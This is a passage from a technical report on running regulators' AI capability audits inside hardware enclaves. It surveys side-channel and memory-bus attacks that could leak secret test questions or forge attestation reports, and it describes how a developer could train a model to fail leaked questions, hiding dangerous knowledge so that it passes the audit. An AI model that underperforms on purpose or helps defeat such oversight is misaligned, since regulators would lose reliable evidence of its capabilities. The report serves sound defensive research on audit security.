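where *P* is the encryption function and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Nothing in the formula changes over time. If a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 to the same address, the host sees one ciphertext, then another, then the first again. AMD lets the host read encrypted memory unless the user turns on a newer protection. TDX returns zeros instead, although a hardware probe on the memory bus could still pick up the ciphertext.

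### How the test questions can leak

Before a language model processes a question, its software splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, the table consists of thousands of short lists. The software calculates which list a token should be in, then searches that list until it finds the token. Hornetz and colleagues used page faults and the cache to follow this search and see where it stopped.

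Researchers ran two small models in a TDX virtual machine and gave each 500 questions from a public dataset, observing each question once. Another language model then cleaned up the recovered text. The attack recovered 287 of the 500 questions exactly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. The recovered text was less than 50% similar to the original in 26 and 14 cases, respectively. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Running the model on a GPU would not prevent the attack, because the CPU usually still does the tokenisation.

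The attacker must first locate each token's entry in memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and thousands of specially written prompts, all sent to the same running program. An audit enclave that accepts only the regulator's test would block this method.

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered text without sending any prompts. They attacked software that saves time by skipping inactive neurons. Many of a model's neurons may output zero for a given token, so the software does not fetch the weights that would multiply those zeros. The memory pages it fetches therefore depend on the token. The host records which pages the software fetches and uses its own copy of the model to search for a token that would produce the same pattern, trying the most likely tokens first.

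The host learns one yes-or-no fact from each neuron, so it needs at least 15 neurons to tell 32,000 tokens apart (2^15 = 32,768). In experiments on TDX with five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, 100 neurons from the first layer were enough to recover both prompts and replies almost perfectly, with scores above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. Monitoring slowed the models by only 3.7% to 7.2%. In a run with fewer neurons, one error changed "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001" and left the rest of the question intact.

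This attack needs the model's weights, which an outsider may not have but a developer under audit does. However, it works only on software that skips inactive neurons. Jo and colleagues located the weights in memory by watching the virtual machine read them from disk. This step might be harder if the enclave received the weights over an encrypted connection. Mixture-of-experts models may have a similar weakness, because they too use different weights for different tokens.

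*Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use ciphertext to find zeros in memory on AMD's chips. The host moves many pages, one after another, to the same physical location, where equal values produce equal ciphertexts. The most common ciphertext usually stands for zero. Yan and colleagues then asked a 13-billion-parameter model for the coordinates of various places and predicted those coordinates from the pattern of zeros in its activations. Their predictions explained about 80% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with 90% in earlier work that used a model's full internal state. They simulated what the host would see in this experiment, so the result is weaker evidence than the attacks on running TDX machines.

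### What a leaked test does to the audit

If the questions leak during a test, that test's score is still valid, because the developer has already committed to its model. But if the regulator believes the questions are still secret and reuses them, the developer can train a later model to get them wrong. The enclave will then run the correct test on the correct model and sign the score, but the regulator can't use that score to judge the model.

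A partial copy of the test may be enough to pass it. Suppose the next model would otherwise answer 600 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the developer recovers as much of the test as Hornetz and colleagues did with Llama 3.2. If the developer can use only the 57.4% of questions recovered exactly, the model will still get about 256 right and fail, because the limit is 49. If the developer can also work out every question whose recovered text was at least 50% similar to the original, only 5.2% of the test remains secret, and the model will get about 31 right and pass.

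The regulator can look for this kind of cheating by mixing new questions with the old ones. If the model gets 3% of the old questions right and 60% of equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably seen the old test. The check works only if the new questions cover the same knowledge and the developer has not trained the model to hide that knowledge more generally.

### How weights can leak

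*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack on weights through the ciphertext channel. The weights do not change while a network runs, but they affect its intermediate results, and the host can record whether each new result changed the ciphertext at its address. Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to turn this record into weights that differ from the originals but perform the same task. They trained it on their own networks, so they did not need to query the victim network or know its structure.

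For image tasks with two classes, the attack used a record of a single run to build substitutes that were 77% to 97% accurate, compared with 90% to 98% for the original networks. With ten classes, it needed records of at least ten runs. One small substitute for a ResNet image classifier was then 68% to 73% accurate, and a vote among 21 substitutes was 91% to 94% accurate, about as good as the original.

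These networks were tiny by current standards. For the largest type, the enclave held only some of the layers. Many of the records came from a simulator because the recording tool did not work with AMD's latest firmware. The results therefore show that ciphertext patterns contain useful information about weights, but not that anyone could copy a large language model this way. In *CIPHERSTEAL*, the same team used the channel to recover a network's inputs.

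Page faults can reveal weights too. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights and biases from SGX, Intel's older type of enclave, by tracking memory accesses. A leak would not make the audit's score wrong, but the risk gives the developer good reason to refuse to send its model to a machine the regulator controls.

Some designs try to save money by putting only part of a model in an enclave. An ordinary GPU does the remaining work on data that the enclave has disguised with random noise. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke designs that prepare the noise in advance and reuse it. They recovered one layer's secrets from an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes, and bypassed the checks meant to catch altered results. The flaw was in the cryptographic design, so a chip without side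 channels would not have prevented these attacks.

### GPUs, timing and the length of replies

NVIDIA's H100 and newer GPUs have a confidential mode, so an enclave can include the GPU that runs the model. This removes many opportunities to observe the model through the CPU. But many users may still choose CPUs, which *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found can be cheaper than a confidential H100 for some workloads.

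The CPU and GPU also have to exchange data through memory that the host can see. They encrypt the data, but the host can time their requests. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) warns that this timing could reveal sensitive information, and recommends making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

Other leaks occur between programs that share NVIDIA hardware. *NVBleed* (2025) used timing and performance counters on the links between GPUs to identify which of 18 applications was running. It also found leaks between separate virtual machines in Google's cloud. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, found a side channel in the feature that divides one GPU's cache among several users. NVIDIA describes this feature as part of the foundation for its confidential computing. Reserving whole GPUs for the audit would help, but a developer that controls the host also controls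 what else runs on the machine.

Encryption hides a reply's text but not its length. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky studied chatbots that send replies one token at a time, so the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of a token. Their system used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of replies and identify the topic of 55%. An enclave that serves users could leak conversations this way even if nobody can observe its memory.

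The audit enclave that Schnabl and colleagues built releases only a total score, so no individual replies cross the network. But the host may still be able to tell how long each answer takes. A developer with a list of likely questions could time its own model on each one and look for matching times.

Padding hides these differences by making every answer take the same time. Suppose answers average 100 tokens, as in the earlier estimate for the prototype, and the enclave pads each one to 200. The test would then take about 30 hours instead of 15 and cost $11.60 instead of $5.80. That is affordable for an audit, but doubling the computation for every user's request would be much harder to justify.

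### CacheWarp and the failure of integrity

In November 2023 researchers disclosed CacheWarp, an attack that let a malicious host undo changes to an enclave's memory without decrypting it. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, it was the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. A processor usually writes a new value to its cache first and copies it to main memory later. CacheWarp made the processor discard the new value before copying it, so the program went back to using the old one.

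Suppose the regulator's program has counted 49 right answers and the model gets another one right. The program writes 50, but the host discards the change, so the count goes back to 49. If the host does this after every further right answer, the model passes. The enclave's measurement covers only the code loaded at the start, so the attack does not change it, and the chip would sign a report containing a false score. The host would have to time each intervention precisely, and page faults and single-stepping can help it do so. Nobody has demonstrated this attack on an AI audit.

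AMD released a patch for its third-generation EPYC server chips and expected no loss of speed. It did not patch earlier generations, because their versions of SEV were never meant to protect integrity. Similar attacks have followed. Unmitigated Risk reports that StackWarp, from January 2026, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The attack lets the host shift the pointer that a program uses to find its temporary data.

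Another 2026 attack, Fabricked, targets the connections between parts of an AMD chip. Tom's Hardware reports that it succeeds every time, without physical access or any code inside the virtual machine. According to the report, it lets the host read memory and forge attestation reports, which would put both the virtual machine's isolation and its attestation in doubt.

### Defences and what they cost

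Manufacturers can patch flaws like CacheWarp, but they leave programmers to defend against many side channels. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to Hornetz and colleagues, points out that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack. The usual method is constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. In an audit, the regulator can require such code and check for it, because the enclave's software is public.

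Hornetz and colleagues tested a token table that hides which entry the software looks up. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds per token, which is small compared with the time the model needs. *OTRO* (2026) also proposes hiding the tokeniser's memory accesses. But fixing the tokeniser is not enough, because the model next looks up a list of numbers for each token in another table. *I Know What You Said* (2025) used the cache to observe this step in models running on ordinary computers, and the replies it recovered were on average 94.8% similar to the originals. The programmers would have to protect this table too, and stop the software from skipping inactive neurons, a shortcut that can make a model up to twice as fast.

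Constant-time code does not stop the ciphertext channel, because the values in memory still change. AMD addresses this with ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host from reading encrypted memory. According to Yan and colleagues, it requires at least a fifth-generation EPYC processor and an optional memory feature, and the user has to request it. When they wrote in 2025, hosts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still read the ciphertext of AMD virtual machines. A regulator should therefore check that ciphertext hiding is on.

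Software inside the enclave can also stop the test if it detects unusual numbers of page faults or cache misses. But an attack that slows the model by only 4% may be hard to distinguish from normal variation, and some questions may leak before the software stops the test.

A simpler precaution is to run the test on a machine that belongs to neither the developer nor the regulator, as Schnabl and colleagues did with Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves have their own processor cores and memory, which avoids many of the leaks that come from sharing hardware, but both parties have to trust Amazon.

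## Physical attacks on encrypted memory and signing keys

Trusting Amazon includes trusting everyone who can open its servers. In principle, an enclave makes this unnecessary, because even the machine's owner should be unable to read the test or sign a report in the chip's name. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes the selling point as locking out the cloud provider. In practice, most cloud customers still trust the provider's staff not to attach probes to the machine. A regulator can't rely on that trust if the developer under audit owns the data centre.

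### Reading a key from encrypted memory

The ciphertext channel described in the previous section exists because server chips use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Ciphertext hiding stops the host's software from reading the ciphertext, but the encrypted data still travel along wires between the processor and the memory modules. An attacker can reach those wires with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a module and its slot.

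The attacker can't decrypt what passes along the wires, but can learn which ciphertext stands for which value. Suppose a program signs reports using a secret number *k*, which it reads as a series of digits from 0 to 3. For each digit, it copies the matching entry of a four-entry table to a fixed place in memory. Before it starts, it prepares the four entries in a known order in that same place, so the attacker sees each ciphertext once and can write a dictionary:

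| Table entry | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9c41 |
| 1 | 27f0 |
| 2 | e35a |
| 3 | 08bd |

If the attacker then sees 27f0, e35a and 08bd, the digits are 1, 2 and 3, and *k* = 1 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3 = 27.

In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, knowing *k* for one signature is enough to find the private key *d*. The signer computes

*s* = (*h* + *r* · *d*)/*k*,

where *h* is a hash of the message and *r* and *s* make up the public signature. Rearranging gives *d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*)/*r*. Let the numbers wrap round at 101 again, with *h* = 10, *r* = 7 and *s* = 28. Then *s* · *k* − *h* = 28 × 27 − 10 = 746, which wraps round to 39. The private key is 20, because 7 × 20 = 140 also wraps round to 39.

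Real keys have about 256 bits, but the dictionary stays small because the program handles only a few bits of *k* at a time. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation, and constant-time code does not prevent this.

### Why servers gave up stronger protection

Intel's first enclaves, in ordinary PCs, were harder to attack in this way. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that their encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the same data produced a different ciphertext each time. They also protected the data's integrity and prevented replay, in which an attacker puts back an old ciphertext.

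To prevent replay, the processor needs a counter for each block of memory so it can tell the latest version from an old one. The counters don't fit on the chip, so the processor must keep them in memory too and protect them with a tree of checks whose top stays on the chip. If each block has 64 bytes and each node of the tree covers eight below it, 512 MB of memory needs eight levels. One terabyte needs twelve levels and about 17 billion counters. A single read may require checking several levels.

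Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Large AI models need that space. The weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up 800 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so a regulator could not simply go back to the older design.

The trade-off was the loss of a property called freshness. The processor can still decrypt what it reads from memory, but can't tell whether it is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

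### From BadRAM to TEE.fail

| Attack | Year | Cost of equipment | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | Under $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Faked attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Redirected and replayed protected memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted an attestation key |
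| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys and other signing keys |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Undid changes to memory and forged a measurement |

BadRAM exploited a small chip on each memory module that describes the module to the processor. By changing the description, an attacker could make two addresses lead to the same physical location (aliasing) and so reach protected memory through an unprotected address. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying they could fake reports and insert backdoors into any SEV-protected virtual machine.

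Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which part of the team then bypassed with Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine checks its memory at start-up, then begins redirecting addresses. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, concluded that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the attack gives full read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

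WireTap observes memory traffic without changing it. According to *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, it extracted an attestation key in about 45 minutes. The researchers used forged reports to obtain encryption keys from two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, which process private data in enclaves. They could then decrypt data across each network, including data on machines they had never touched.

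TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, read DDR5 memory traffic with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. WireTap and Battering RAM had both needed DDR4, an older type of memory, so newer servers with DDR5 had seemed safe. Cost had also seemed to be a barrier, because a 2020 attack by Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, needed equipment worth about $170,000.

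The attacked Intel machines had every available update and Intel's top trust rating, so a regulator would have had no reason to reject their attestation reports. AMD handles its attestation key in a separate security processor, which a probe on main memory can't reach. But Chuang and colleagues extracted other signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips, even though ciphertext hiding was on.

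The result most relevant to AI concerns NVIDIA's GPUs. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that a GPU's attestation report is not tied to the virtual machine using the GPU. This let Chuang and colleagues present a report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They ran a chat interface for a language model with no enclave protection, and it passed NVIDIA's check. They also needed a forged report from the Intel processor, so the GPU's report adds little assurance once someone has stolen the processor's key.

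### Attacks in 2026

The interposer in TEE.fail could only read memory, and the attackers had to slow the memory down, which an inspector might notice. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, works at full speed and drops selected writes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. Its effect resembles that of CacheWarp, which AMD could patch, but DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness check in the memory encryption itself.

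De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop on TDX to take over page tables, the lists that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears a new table before using it, but DDRop discards those writes, so entries the attacker prepared earlier stay in place. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address.

This access allowed two attacks that matter for an audit. In one, the researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host copy its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original settings, and the machine's attestation status never changed. A developer could copy the regulator's questions this way while the enclave still produced a genuine report.

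In the other, they overwrote the measurement of a virtual machine that they had started themselves. The genuine chip then used its own key to sign a false report that this machine was running trusted code, so they did not need to steal a key.

Two other results show that an attacker can sometimes forge AMD's reports without opening the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so important protections never start. Like Fabricked, it lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge valid reports.

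*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a secret seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's third-generation server chip, using software alone. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from such a seed, with a new key for each firmware version. Anyone with the seed can compute the keys for later versions too, so updating the firmware does not stop the attacker, and a chip with old, vulnerable firmware can appear to be up to date.

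### How far one stolen key reaches

A developer can forge reports without attacking the audited machine. It can buy another server with the same type of chip, extract the key in its own laboratory, and use it to sign reports about any machine. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, even a processor from a different manufacturer can then pass as one that Intel protects. Searching the audited data centre for an interposer would not reveal the attack.

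In a design like that of Schnabl and colleagues, a developer with one stolen signing key could fake the whole audit. The regulator expects a signed report containing the measurement of the public audit program and an encryption key for sending the questions. The developer can copy the measurement, insert its own encryption key and sign the report with the stolen key. When the regulator sends the encrypted questions, the developer can decrypt them and forge a second report giving a score of 3%. The developer can do this without running an enclave, and perhaps without running a model. The prototype used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which none of these attacks targeted.

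This works if the regulator checks only that some genuine chip signed the report. Suppose the regulator accepts any of a million chips, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of having leaked its key. The chance that at least one key has leaked is then about 63%. If the regulator accepts only 20 particular chips, the chance is about one in 50,000. The 63% figure understates the risk of accepting every chip, because a developer can buy a server and attack it deliberately rather than rely on a chance leak.

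Intel's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip's identity number. A thief can use the key anywhere but, as Sakurai points out, can't change that number. A regulator that knows which chip should have signed a report can therefore use the number to reject one signed with another chip's key.

### A threat model that leaves out the owner

A threat model is a manufacturer's list of the attackers its product should resist. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that threat models for enclaves have always excluded physical attacks. Both manufacturers gave this exclusion as their answer.

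Intel said that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. It pointed out that it had published these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public vulnerability database. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends the same position to DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

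This position does not always rule out a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists patches from December 2025 for an attack that also required physical access. AMD chose to provide them as an additional layer of defence. But the memory encryption is built into the processor's circuitry, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change it on existing chips.

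The exclusion is reasonable for the hospital that rents a cloud machine, because the enclave keeps out hackers and other customers, and the cloud company's guards keep out physical intruders.

When a developer runs its own data centre, the party being audited controls physical access to the machines. Some blockchain services already operate under similar conditions, because they let anyone join with a machine in any location as long as it presents a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues broke one of these services, BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have profited from its secrets without being noticed. These services had relied on enclaves to protect against physical attacks by the machine's operator, which the manufacturers had said enclaves could not do. A regulator would make the same mistake if it relied on a report from the developer's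 own machine to rule out tampering by the developer.

Treaties are a harder case because, if two countries agreed that each would test its own models at home, the state under inspection would control the building, the staff and perhaps the delivery of the chips. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering in transit and legal compulsion as ways to get the brief access that DDRop needs. A government can arrange all three, and the cost of the equipment would not matter to it. This evidence fits Ansari's judgement that no current mechanism is adequate when a capable state runs the servers.

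Cheating could still be risky for a company, because an employee could report it and the company could lose its licence if a regulator caught it using an interposer. These risks may deter most companies, but a regulator should attribute that deterrence to employment law, inspections and penalties, not to the chip.

### Integrity modes

Intel offers two integrity modes for TDX. The default, logical integrity, checks whether the software using a block of memory is allowed to access it. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, also stores a short code, computed with a secret key, alongside each block so the processor can detect changes. Intel recommends cryptographic integrity against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM and provides it on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server chips.

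De Meulemeester and colleagues tested how well cryptographic integrity protects against DDRop. It stops an attacker from tampering with another virtual machine's memory, so the debug-mode attack fails. But the attacker can still forge the measurement of its own virtual machine, because the processor protects that machine's data with the machine's own key. The regulator therefore can't be sure it is talking to the genuine audit enclave. The developer could start a rogue machine, make it look like the enclave and wait for the regulator to send it the questions.

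Integrity codes also don't protect against a device that only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail. Stopping both kinds of attack would require encryption that changes with each write and a freshness check that works for a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a problem for further research. AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November 2026 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but they belong to its Versal line, not the EPYC line that runs confidential virtual machines.

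### Guarded sites and registers of known machines

Until better chips arrive, the regulator can keep attackers away from its current ones. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that a random attacker can't walk into a Google data centre and attach an interposer. It also estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, while *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that says three. A technician could carry out the attack in either time during a routine visit, so the site needs rules such as never letting anyone work on a server alone.

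Guarding a site does not help if the developer can present a report from a machine elsewhere. An ordinary attestation report does not include the chip's location. Several schemes add the location by having someone vouch for particular machines.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud company | Works only on AMD chips, and other organisations probably can't use it |
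| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only on Intel chips |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre's operator, through a separate security module | Adds 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the module may have flaws of its own |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Requires costly inspections |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Exists only as a prototype |

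Sakurai, who compares the five, also designed TEE Anchor. An organisation reads the identity number of each chip it manages and signs a certificate for that number. The regulator checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip's number in the report matches a certificate. The second check adds about five milliseconds. A developer that has stolen a key from one of its own chips fails this check, because the organisation has not signed a certificate for that chip.

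Who signs the certificate matters more than its format. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's endorsement as a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner. This can reassure a hospital that its machine belongs to a large cloud company, but it doesn't help a regulator if the named owner is the developer being audited, who could physically tamper with the machine. For an audit, the regulator or an independent inspector would have to sign the list of machines and control access to them. For a treaty, a register like the Proof of Cloud Alliance's seems more suitable because no single party decides what goes on the list, though the two sides might prefer unanimity to a majority vote.

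A register identifies a chip but not its location. Someone could take a listed processor out of the building, extract its key and return the processor, so the machine needs tamper-evident seals. The key might also have leaked before registration. The regulator can reduce this risk by buying the chips itself through a supplier the developer doesn't know about, and by resetting the stored keys on Intel machines when they arrive.

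Software attacks can still expose a listed chip's key without anyone entering the building. The regulator then has to remove that chip from the list and repeat any audit that relied on it. TEE Anchor lets the organisation that signed a certificate cancel it without waiting for the manufacturer. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a signature forged with the stolen key looks exactly like a real one.

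## What an attestation report proves and leaves out

If the chip works as specified, nobody has stolen its key and it is on the regulator's list of guarded machines, a signed report proves that the chip loaded software with a particular hash. The regulator also wants to establish that this software is the published audit program, that the program works as its authors claim, and that the secret questions reach it without anyone else reading them.

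Much of the evidence on how this inference can fail comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing service, which runs a language model in enclaves to summarise users' encrypted messages. The design is meant to prevent Meta, which owns WhatsApp, from reading them. Trail of Bits reviewed the service before its launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 findings, eight of high severity. Many of the report's scenarios involve dishonest engineers at Meta. An audit has a similar problem, because the company that runs the machines has a reason to cheat.

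### From the manufacturer's key to the regulator's decision

On AMD's server chips, AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each chip's own key. The chip's key then signs the report. The regulator has to check every signature.

| Link | What the regulator checks | What a missing check lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | The chip's certificate leads back to the manufacturer | A report from an invented chip |
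| Firmware version | The certificate is for a version with the latest fixes | A report from firmware with known flaws |
| Measurement | The hash matches the agreed program | Any program the developer chooses |
| Fresh challenge | The report contains a random number the regulator has just sent | An old report |
| Signature | The chip's key signed this exact report | A report that somebody has edited |
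| Policy | Settings, such as debug mode, are safe | The right program on an insecure machine |

The firmware version appears in both the report and AMD's certificate, and WhatsApp's app wrongly relied on the one in the report. The firmware writes that number, so an attacker who had taken over version 1 could write 5. The certificate ties the signing key to a version, and firmware at version 1 normally can't derive the key for version 5, so comparing the two numbers would have revealed the false version number. The comparison doesn't help with AMD's third-generation server chips, because the seeds extracted from them also yield the keys for later versions.

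The app also didn't send a fresh random value for the enclave to include in its report, so an attacker who broke into a single enclave once could copy its report and the private key for its connections, then impersonate the service from any computer. Hess and colleagues describe how engineers could do this with a chip they had bought themselves, without touching Meta's servers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that Meta now puts a random value from the user's app in every report.

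The signature can be trusted only if the mathematics behind it is sound, and the announcements of December 2026 put that in some doubt. The policy depends on the regulator knowing which settings matter. For example, WhatsApp's app checked that debug mode was off, but not that ciphertext hiding was on. Meta replied that its software did not yet support several of the recommended settings.

Even the code that makes these checks can have gaps. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's service for running phone users' AI requests in the cloud. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that checks whether every successful attestation belongs to the current session. If no attestation succeeded, the function has nothing to check and reports success. Other code should prevent this, so the reviewers did not count it as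 a vulnerability, but they recommended that the function return a failure instead.

### From a hash to a trustworthy program

A regulator that makes all these checks correctly still has to distinguish four claims:

1. The enclave loaded software with this hash.
2. Somebody built that software from the published source code.
3. The source code does what its authors claim.
4. The regulator's connection ends inside that enclave.

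The report contains only the claim about the hash. To link the hash to the source code, the regulator needs a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ because compilers record the time or process files in a different order. If the build is reproducible, the regulator can compile the audit program and compare its hash with the one in the report.

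Outsiders could not reproduce the software builds for WhatsApp's enclaves. Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer who replaces the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, with a version that checks only the first four bytes of another file's hash instead of all 32. Finding a malicious file that matches those four bytes takes about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, or about seven minutes on a computer that tries ten million a second. The altered boot loader would behave normally in every ordinary test, and Meta would publish its hash along with a legitimate update. Meta has since automated its builds and made their origin easier to trace, but they were not fully reproducible when Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes.

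A transparency log helps outsiders find out which programs a company has run. It is a public list of hashes that the company can add to but should be unable to delete from. WhatsApp's app connects to an enclave only if the enclave's hash is in a log that the internet company Cloudflare signs. A malicious program can still get into the log, but researchers can then find and examine it.

The log has to be the same for everyone. In the version that Trail of Bits reviewed, Cloudflare signed each edition separately, so it could in principle have shown different histories to different people. The recommended repair includes the previous edition's hash in the next one:

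*D*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*D*ₙ, *T*ₙ₊₁),

where *H* is the hash function, *D*ₙ is the hash for edition *n* and *T*ₙ₊₁ is the new entry. Two people who agree on the latest hash then agree on the whole history. The app also has to consult the right log. WhatsApp's app originally accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, so an engineer could have registered a malicious program there.

Neither a reproducible build nor a log shows that the source code is correct, so somebody has to read and test it. One WhatsApp enclave was supposed to check that its model files were in the log before starting. When Trail of Bits altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. The hash was still correct because the faulty code was part of the approved program. A regulator can find such mistakes cheaply by testing with deliberately bad inputs.

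### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

A correct program can still go wrong if it trusts data that arrives after the chip has computed the measurement. WhatsApp's enclaves read some settings from a virtual disk that the host supplied, including environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra file of code into a program. A dishonest engineer could have disguised malicious code as a certificate from the transparency log, put it on the disk and used this variable to run it without changing the enclave's hash. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and restricts which characters the others can contain.

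Another route was through ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. Trail of Bits added a table for a made-up device, and the program in it wrote a value the reviewers had chosen into the enclave's memory. In an audit, a developer could use this kind of access to read the questions or change the count of correct answers. Meta added a boot loader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

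The measurement also leaves out a model's weights, which the audit enclave of Schnabl and colleagues hashes separately. The method of hashing matters. WhatsApp's system hashed the contents of each file in a folder, arranged the results in order of filename, and hashed the list. The filenames themselves were not part of the hash. Suppose an audit used this method and always loaded the file called "model":

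| | Harmless weights | Dangerous weights | Order of contents in the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder for the audit | model | old | Harmless, dangerous |
| Folder for users | backup | model | Harmless, dangerous |

The two folders have the same hash, but the enclave would load different models from them. Hess and colleagues recommend packing the folder into a single file that preserves the names, then hashing that file. Meta left the finding unresolved, replying that these files cannot make the enclave run unapproved code and that internal controls make the attack harder. An audit could not rely on that answer, because swapping the weights changes the result even if no unapproved code runs.

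Weight files can also contain code. WhatsApp's enclaves loaded weights from pickle files, a Python format that can run arbitrary commands when a program opens the file. Meta fixed this problem. A regulator should insist on a format that holds only numbers.

The last gap was that Meta's enclaves switched on the confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs but did not check the GPUs' own attestation reports. An attacker could have connected a device that imitated a GPU, recorded the users' messages and passed the work to a real GPU in ordinary mode. In an audit, the device could also lower the score by returning wrong answers. Meta added the check, but a GPU's report does not prove that the GPU is in the same machine as the enclave.

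### Connections that end outside the enclave

The regulator also needs to know that it is sending its questions to the enclave that produced the report. Most services use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, in which two computers agree on a shared secret over a public network. Suppose they calculate with powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The regulator picks 5 and sends 2^5 = 32. The server picks 7, calculates 2^7 = 128, and sends the remainder, 27. The regulator then computes 27^5 and the server computes 32^7. Both get a remainder of 39, from which they derive the keys that encrypt everything afterwards. With realistically large numbers, an eavesdropper who sees the two numbers sent should be unable to work out the shared secret. The server also signs the exchange with a private key, so that the regulator knows who sent the 27.

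Attested TLS adds an attestation report. In a common design, the enclave creates the private signing key and includes a hash of the matching public key in the report. The regulator then knows that the signing key came from the right enclave, but not that the enclave picked the 7.

A developer that obtains this signing key, for example through a side channel, can put its own computer between the regulator and the enclave, even if the chip's separate attestation key remains safe. The developer picks the 7 and signs the 27 itself. When the regulator sends a fresh challenge, the developer forwards it to the enclave and passes back the genuine report. Every check succeeds, and the regulator encrypts its questions with a key that the developer knows. The developer copies the questions, sends them on to the enclave and returns the genuine score. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in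 Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

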